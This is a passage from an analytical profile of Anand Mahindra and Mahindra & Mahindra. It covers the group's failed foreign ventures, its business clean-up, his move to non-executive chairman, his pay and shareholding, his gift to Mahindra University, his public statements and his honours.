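Renault and M&M parted after what Business Today called four years of friction, and M&M went on selling the Logan as the Verito. The Navistar venture launched its heavier trucks late, faced cheaper Indian rivals and lost Rs 186 crore in 2010/11. M&M has stayed in trucks since, but wrote down the value of the business in 2022-23. In 2025-26 it bought SML Isuzu, a bus and truck maker, but the two businesses together have only 6 per cent of the market. SML, now SML Mahindra, is to take over M&M's truck and bus division for Rs 525 crore by the end of January 2027, according to IANS's *SML Mahindra Q2 profit drops 43 pc to Rs 12 crore* (2026). M&M controls SML, so it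 will remain in the business.

### SsangYong

SsangYong was M&M's largest foreign purchase. The Korean carmaker had filed for bankruptcy in January 2009 after strikes and a collapse in sales under its Chinese owner, SAIC. M&M planned to develop vehicles with SsangYong and to use its dealers in Russia, Latin America and western Europe.

Business Today thought in 2011 that M&M's purchase of SsangYong had gone more smoothly than Tata Motors' 2008 purchase of Jaguar Land Rover, for which Tata had taken on heavy debt. M&M had dropped out of the bidding for Jaguar Land Rover. SsangYong had no debt, and the magazine described its operations as profitable, although the same article reports that it lost Rs 220 crore in 2010. The magazine's judgment looks worse now, because Jaguar Land Rover became Tata Motors' main source of profit for several years while SsangYong kept needing money.

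By 2020 M&M owned about 75 per cent of SsangYong. That April M&M's board refused to fund a rescue plan and offered only some short-term help. Anish Shah, who later succeeded Mahindra as head of the group's management, told the consulting firm BCG that this was the toughest decision of the period. SsangYong defaulted on its loans and applied for court receivership in December 2020, which the Seoul Bankruptcy Court granted in April 2021. A sale to Edison Motors, a small maker of electric buses, collapsed in March 2022 when the buyer failed to pay. KG Group, a Korean conglomerate, took over the company later that year and renamed it KG Mobility.

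M&M based the XUV300, a small sport utility vehicle launched in 2019, on a SsangYong design. But it could have licensed a design for much less than it cost to own a struggling carmaker for ten years.

### From the Bijli to the Earthshot Prize

M&M launched the Bijli, India's first electric three-wheeler, in 1999. M&M never found a workable business model for it, according to Business Today's *It began with Bijli in 1999* (2026). M&M returned to electric vehicles with Reva in 2010, and Reva's successor company launched an electric three-wheeler, the Treo, in 2018.

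Mahindra has traced the group's later success to the Bijli, but Shah's account suggests that M&M came close to giving up on three-wheelers. Selling combustion-engine models, it had only 5 or 6 per cent of the market, and managers considered closing the business. They switched it to electric vehicles instead, using the factories and dealers they already had. M&M's share of the electric market was at one point 60 to 70 per cent. It fell to 40 per cent in 2025-26 as competitors arrived, though M&M still leads.

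On 17 November 2026 Mahindra Last Mile Mobility, the subsidiary that makes these vehicles, won £1 million and the Earthshot Prize for clean air, an environmental award founded by Prince William. The Earthshot Prize's *Our Biggest Summit Yet* (2026) credits the company with showing that the switch to electric vehicles can be profitable. *Mahindra wins Earthshot Prize for affordable e-rickshaws, clean air push* (Senjo, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Suman Mishra, collected the award.

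Electric cars are at an earlier stage. M&M sold more than 41,000 electric sport utility vehicles in the ten months to January 2026, but the business lost Rs 102 crore before interest and tax in the last quarter of 2025. Tata Motors leads M&M in electric sales by 37,803 vehicles, according to Business Standard's *TaMo keeps M&M in its rearview as EV sales drive lead* (2026).

### Too many weak businesses

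Critics argued that M&M had spread its money over too many businesses that earned too little. The Morning Context, an Indian business publication, called the clean-up that followed "necessary". Shah told BCG that the group "fell off a cliff" because it had invested in foreign subsidiaries that went on to make losses, and that it lost about 70 per cent of its market value in the 18 months after August 2018. Most of that fall came before the pandemic.

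M&M's return on equity, its profit as a percentage of shareholders' money, also fell, from 13.8 per cent in 2018-19 to 0.3 per cent in 2019-20.

Mahindra's way of delegating may have contributed. Hemant Luthra, who ran the components business, bought three European forging companies before the 2008 financial crisis, in deals he said were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He told Outlook Business that "not once was I asked questions about valuation". His superiors asked whether M&M could trust the people, whether the cultures were similar and whether the technology was right. Luthra meant this as praise, and he settled the prices with the group's finance chief. But whether an acquisition pays off depends largely on its price, and the forging companies were soon in trouble.

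Mahindra did try to limit his risks, however. He often brought in private equity firms to share them, and he gave up on buying Jaguar Land Rover. In 2011 he also defended the failures, calling them invaluable lessons and arguing that both partners had gained from the Renault venture. His best example is the Ford venture, because the workers who first assembled the Scorpio had come from building the Escort. The defence is weaker for the other failures. Almost any failure teaches something, but the lessons also have to be worth the losses, and M&M had been learning from failed car ventures since the 1990s.

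The clean-up began in 2020, while Mahindra was still executive chairman, and Shah says Mahindra's support made it much easier. M&M set a target of 18 per cent for return on equity and sorted its businesses into three groups. It kept those with a clear path to the target and those whose strategic value it could measure, and decided to exit the rest. The company now describes the test as a "clear right to win" and a credible path to long-term value, with no numerical target. After SsangYong, the group exited 15 loss-making companies in 12 to 15 months.

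Return on equity recovered to 14.8 per cent in 2021-22, passed the target in 2023-24 and reached 20 per cent in 2025-26. Shah says M&M's market value grew twelvefold in five years. Part of that was recovery, because the company had lost 70 per cent of its 2018 value. If Shah measured from the bottom, M&M ended the five years worth about 3.6 times its 2018 value. The exits alone cannot explain the improvement, because new vehicles also contributed a great deal. In the quarter to September 2026, the vehicle business's profit rose 55 per cent while farm profits fell, according to Business Standard's *M&M Q2 consolidated profit rises 25% to ₹4,588 cr* (2026).

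M&M is still losing money on some of its foreign purchases. It reported that in 2025-26 it decided to exit Sampo, a Finnish harvester maker, and Erkunt, a Turkish foundry, and to liquidate Mitsubishi Agricultural Machinery in Japan. Write-downs on its foreign farm businesses cost it Rs 568 crore in the last quarter of 2025. A gain of Rs 554 crore from selling shares in CIE, its Spanish partner in car components, offset nearly all of that.

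In November 2026 Mahindra & Mahindra announced the sale of its whole stake in the foundry company Erkunt Sanayi, according to a summary of its *Half-year Financial Report*. It also announced an agreement to sell 51 per cent of Novavayu Aerospace, which the group had created only in July 2026, to the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer. That sale, for a token Rs 5.1 lakh, would bring Embraer in as a partner. The group also continues to enter new fields such as life insurance, where it formed a venture with the Canadian insurer Manulife in November 2025.

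## What has he done as non-executive chairman, and how has he been honoured?

Anand Mahindra became managing director of M&M in 1997 and led the company in executive posts for more than 24 years. In August 2012 he succeeded his uncle Keshub as chairman while remaining managing director. He became executive chairman in November 2016, which kept him in management, and has been non-executive chairman since 12 November 2021.

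### The SEBI rule

Mahindra changed roles because Regulation 17(1B) of SEBI's listing rules required the 500 largest listed companies to have a non-executive chairman who was not related to the managing director or chief executive. A board is supposed to supervise a company's managers, and a chairman who is also a manager, as Mahindra was until 2021, has to supervise himself.

Mahindra & Mahindra announced in *Mahindra announces top management succession plans* (2019) that he would become non-executive chairman on 1 April 2020, SEBI's first deadline. But on 10 January 2020 SEBI postponed the deadline to 1 April 2022, and the board unanimously asked him to stay as executive chairman until his term ended on 11 November 2021, according to the company's *Anand Mahindra to continue to be the Executive Chairman* (2020).

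The delay kept Mahindra in charge of the managers for another 19 months. Under the original plan, Anish Shah would have answered directly to the board from April 2020 for every business except vehicles and tractors. Instead, Shah and Pawan Goenka, the managing director, continued to report to Mahindra.

Mahindra became non-executive when his term ended, more than four months before the new deadline. On 22 March 2022, ten days before that deadline, SEBI made the rule voluntary. The board could then have proposed a new executive post for him, but Mahindra & Mahindra told shareholders that year that he would remain non-executive. This suggests that he and the board had come to accept the change whether or not the rule required it. Reversing it would also have been awkward, because Shah had been running the company for almost a year.

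### Handing over to Anish Shah

Shah became managing director and chief executive on 2 April 2021, the day after Goenka retired. The board's nomination committee had spent a year reviewing the succession because several senior managers were about to retire. It interviewed internal candidates and "considered the prospect of external candidates", which may mean it interviewed nobody from outside.

M&M prepared Shah for the post in two stages. He joined the board in April 2020 as deputy managing director and group chief financial officer, and took charge of all the group's businesses a year later. Rajesh Jejurikar, who ran vehicles and tractors, reported to Goenka during the first year and then to Shah. Like Goenka, Shah is not a member of the Mahindra family, so the family has kept the chairmanship and left management to professionals, much as Keshub did before 1991.

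### How far he stepped back

In the 2019 announcement, Mahindra said he would be the "conscience keeper of the Mahindra Group", the custodian of its values and a watchdog for its shareholders. He added that internal audit would continue to report to him.

Internal auditors check a company's controls and accounts. Managers find it harder to suppress bad news if these auditors report to someone outside management, which was an argument for the arrangement. But it also gave Mahindra, a non-executive chairman who was a promoter rather than an independent director, his own source of information about the business. The duties M&M later put to shareholders do not include internal audit, so the arrangement may have lapsed.

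Mahindra & Mahindra has broadened its description of his role since 2019. It first described him as a mentor and sounding board for the managing director on matters going to the board, especially strategic planning, risk and dealings with the outside world. The role described in its *Annual Report FY2021* also included advising senior management and playing an important part in building the Mahindra brand.

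In 2026 the company told shareholders that the group's growth plans required his "active participation in key decision-making processes" and more of his time, according to Mahindra & Mahindra's latest annual report. That sounds closer to management than mentoring does. But the board was justifying a pay rise for him, so it had a reason to make the job sound large.

M&M classes him as non-executive but not independent. In 2019 the company said his move would make the board more independent. The move reduced the number of executives on the board but did not add an independent director.

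Shah speaks for the group on how it will operate. Rediff's *How Mahindra Group Is Embracing AI For Global Leadership* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he called for the group to use artificial intelligence at scale in all its work. Mahindra's statements that month were about the world economy and the company's general direction. Mahindra also chaired the annual meeting on 30 July and answered the shareholders' questions himself, according to Mahindra & Mahindra's *Proceedings of the 80th Annual General Meeting* (2026).

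He seems to have given up running the company while keeping a good deal of influence over it. Managers report to Shah, who led the group's exit from weak businesses. It is unclear what happens when the two men disagree, as neither has described such a case in public.

### His pay

M&M pays Mahindra half of his remuneration monthly and half as commission. The total has risen by exactly 10 per cent three times since 2024.

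| From | Pay a year | Shareholders' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2021 | Rs 5 crore | 6 August 2021 |
| 1 April 2024 | Rs 5.5 crore | 31 July 2024 |
| 1 April 2025 | Rs 6.05 crore | 31 July 2025 |
| 1 April 2026 | Rs 6.655 crore | 30 July 2026 |

For 2025-26 he received Rs 6.18 crore, according to Mahindra & Mahindra, made up of basic pay and Rs 12.9 lakh in fees for attending meetings. The company also pays for an office, staff and security for him, which the total does not include. He may receive other benefits worth up to 100 per cent of his pay, as well as benefits from a retirement scheme that shareholders approved in 2017. As a promoter, he cannot receive stock options.

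Mahindra's pay is far below the usual legal limit. Indian company law normally limits the pay of non-executive directors to 1 per cent of net profit, which for M&M in 2025-26 would have been about Rs 208 crore. The resolution would let the company pay Mahindra even if his pay exceeded that limit.

Mahindra & Mahindra expected his pay in 2026-27 to again exceed half the total for all its non-executive directors. SEBI requires shareholders to approve such pay every year by special resolution, which needs at least three votes in favour for every vote against. The promoters hold less than a fifth of the shares, so they cannot pass the resolution without the support of other investors.

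Shareholders approved his original five-year terms by special resolution in 2021, according to Mahindra & Mahindra's stock-exchange filing, and approved his pay again in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The terms they voted on in July 2026 run until 31 July 2027. The company published the votes for and against in a separate filing, listed the next day in its *Result of AGM* (2026).

### His shares and the promoters' stake

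In March 2026 Mahindra held 1,430,008 shares in his own name, or 0.12 per cent of the company, and his wife, Anuradha, held another 457,090, according to Trendlyne's *Mahindra & Mahindra Latest Shareholding Pattern* (2026). The dividend of Rs 33 a share due that July would bring him about Rs 4.7 crore on his own shares, which is less than his pay.

The promoters as a group held 18.45 per cent of M&M. Nearly all of that belonged to Prudential Management & Services, a private company with 10.82 per cent, and the M&M Benefit Trust, with 6.91 per cent. Canmoney (2026) names Mahindra and Ranjan Pant, another M&M director, as the trust's trustees. Trustees control shares on behalf of the beneficiaries, so the trust adds to Mahindra's influence but not necessarily to his wealth.

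Institutions such as mutual funds, insurers and foreign investors held about 68 per cent of M&M, and together they could easily outvote the promoters. Mahindra's position therefore depends partly on their support, as it did in 2000, when the family's holdings in group businesses were already low.

By September 2026 the promoters' stake had fallen to 18.39 per cent, according to Upstox's *Mahindra & Mahindra Shareholding Pattern* (2026). The decline was probably due mainly to a gift.

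### The gift to Mahindra University

In August 2026 Mahindra and his wife gave M&M shares worth about Rs 300 crore to Mahindra University in Hyderabad. The group founded the university in 2020, and he is its chancellor. Together with earlier contributions, the gift completed a family pledge of Rs 500 crore, according to Mahindra University's *Announcing contribution of M&M shares by Anuradha and Anand Mahindra* (2026).

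The university disclosed the value of the shares but not their number. At the price of Rs 3,450 in late November 2026, Rs 300 crore would be about 870,000 shares. The promoters' stake fell by roughly 730,000 shares between June and September, though this estimate is based on rounded percentages and the true figure could be over 850,000. The estimates are close enough to suggest that the gift explains most or all of the fall. If the couple donated shares held in their own names, they gave away between a third and a half of those shares.

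Mahindra University sold the shares at once. It announced the gift on 12 August and the completed sale the next day, in *Announcing monetisation of M&M shares received as endowment contribution* (2026). It therefore has cash to spend on scholarships, research and buildings, and the gift's value no longer depends on M&M's share price.

The family made the pledge in March 2024 and planned to pay it over the five financial years to March 2029, so it finished well ahead of schedule. Deccan Chronicle's *Anand Mahindra Announces Landmark Personal Pledge to Mahindra University* reported that the family also promised Rs 50 crore for a school of education named after Mahindra's mother. The money supports an institution that carries the family's name, but it is still a large personal sacrifice. The August gift alone was worth about 45 years of Mahindra's current pay from M&M.

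### What he says in public

Mahindra has more than 11 million followers on X, formerly Twitter, up from about 9 million in 2022, and often uses it to promote the group. Business Today's *'Only SEVEN in the world'* (2026) reports, for example, that in December 2026 he celebrated Mahindra Aerostructures being one of only seven companies in Airbus's top rank of suppliers and said the challenge now was to stay there.

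His main message to shareholders in 2026 was that M&M should go into "attack mode". The phrase comes from Formula E, a racing series for electric cars, in which drivers can leave the fastest line to gain a temporary boost in power. Business Today's *Anand Mahindra wants M&M to go into 'attack mode' amid global uncertainty* (2026) reported that he was using the phrase by 7 July. He made it the theme of his speech at the annual meeting on 30 July.

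He argued in the speech that wars, trade disputes and broken supply chains were reasons to invest, because companies that waited for certainty would fall behind. He said India could gain as a "connector economy", with a large home market and enough skilled people to attract manufacturers moving their supply chains. Open Magazine's *Anand Mahindra's 'Attack Mode' Explained* (2026) lists his evidence that M&M was ready, including a rise in its granted patents from 56 to more than 1,300 in ten years and a plan to invest Rs 15,000 crore in Nagpur over the next decade.

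The Nagpur plan is less aggressive than the slogan. It comes to Rs 1,500 crore a year, or about a tenth of M&M's profit in 2025-26. Developing the Scorpio took a far larger share of the company's profit at the time.

In January 2025 he joined a national debate about working hours. S. N. Subrahmanyan, the chairman of Larsen & Toubro, had advocated a 90-hour week, and N. R. Narayana Murthy, a founder of the software company Infosys, had earlier called for 70 hours. Mahindra told a conference of young people in Delhi that the debate was going in the wrong direction because the quality of work mattered more than the quantity. M&M had applied a similar principle to bonuses at Kandivli in 1991.

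He has offered more encouragement than forecasts about artificial intelligence and jobs. He told Mahindra University's graduates in 2026 that careers such as law, medicine and engineering no longer offered a reliable template, and that new jobs were appearing as quickly as old ones disappeared. Abidi (2026), in *Anand Mahindra Tells Graduates to Pair Adaptability with 'Deeply Human' Skills*, reports that he compared them to the X-Men, comic-book heroes with unusual powers, because they had grown up with constant change and were used to working with machines. He urged them to rely on ethics, humility and curiosity, which he said machines could not supply. Abidi's account of the speech includes no figures to support the claim about new jobs.

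### State honours and magazine rankings

Mahindra's highest Indian honour is the Padma Bhushan, the country's third-highest civilian award. The government named him in the 2020 list for his work in trade and industry. The pandemic delayed the ceremony, and the President presented the award in November 2021.

He had earlier received honours from Italy, which made him a Grand Officer of the Order of the Star of Italy in 2013, and from France, which made him a Knight of the Legion of Honour in 2016. Grand Officer is the second-highest regular grade in the Italian order, while Knight is the lowest of the Legion's five ranks.

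Magazines and business organisations have also given him many unofficial honours. Fortune listed him among the world's 50 greatest leaders in 2014, and Barron's named him among the 30 best chief executives in 2016. The Reserve Bank of India's profile also lists awards from CNBC in 2006, the Economic Times and Ernst & Young in 2009, and Forbes India in 2013.

Such rankings are poor predictors of later performance. Barron's chose him just as M&M's shares began five years of lagging far behind the Sensex. Some awards also come from organisations he has been involved with. In 2026 he received the first Terra Carta and Astra Carta Award from the Sustainable Markets Initiative, a body on which he had served.

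### Public posts

Mahindra sits on the central board of the Reserve Bank of India, whose currency controls had prevented his family from paying for Harvard. The board oversees the bank's general affairs, while a separate committee sets interest rates. The Reserve Bank regulates Mahindra Finance, a large lender in the Mahindra Group, so he has to keep the two roles separate.

He is a former president of the Confederation of Indian Industry, one of the country's main business associations, and a former director of the National Stock Exchange. In 2022 he was on the board of Invest India, the government's agency for attracting investment, but M&M no longer lists that post. He has advised the World Bank on its Doing Business reports and served on the board of the UN Global Compact, which encourages companies to adopt principles on human rights, labour and the environment.

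### Nanhi Kali

His best-known charitable project in India is Nanhi Kali, which has supported the schooling of girls from poor families for three decades. He also chairs the Naandi Foundation, a charity that educates girls, trains young people for work and helps small farmers.

M&M now says Nanhi Kali has supported nearly a million girls, while in 2022 it said just over 330,000. If both figures are right, the programme reached about twice as many girls in the next four years as in all the years before. It may have grown very quickly, but the earlier figure could have been out of date, or the charity may have changed how it counts. Neither total shows how long each girl received help or how many finished school, which would better measure what the programme has achieved.
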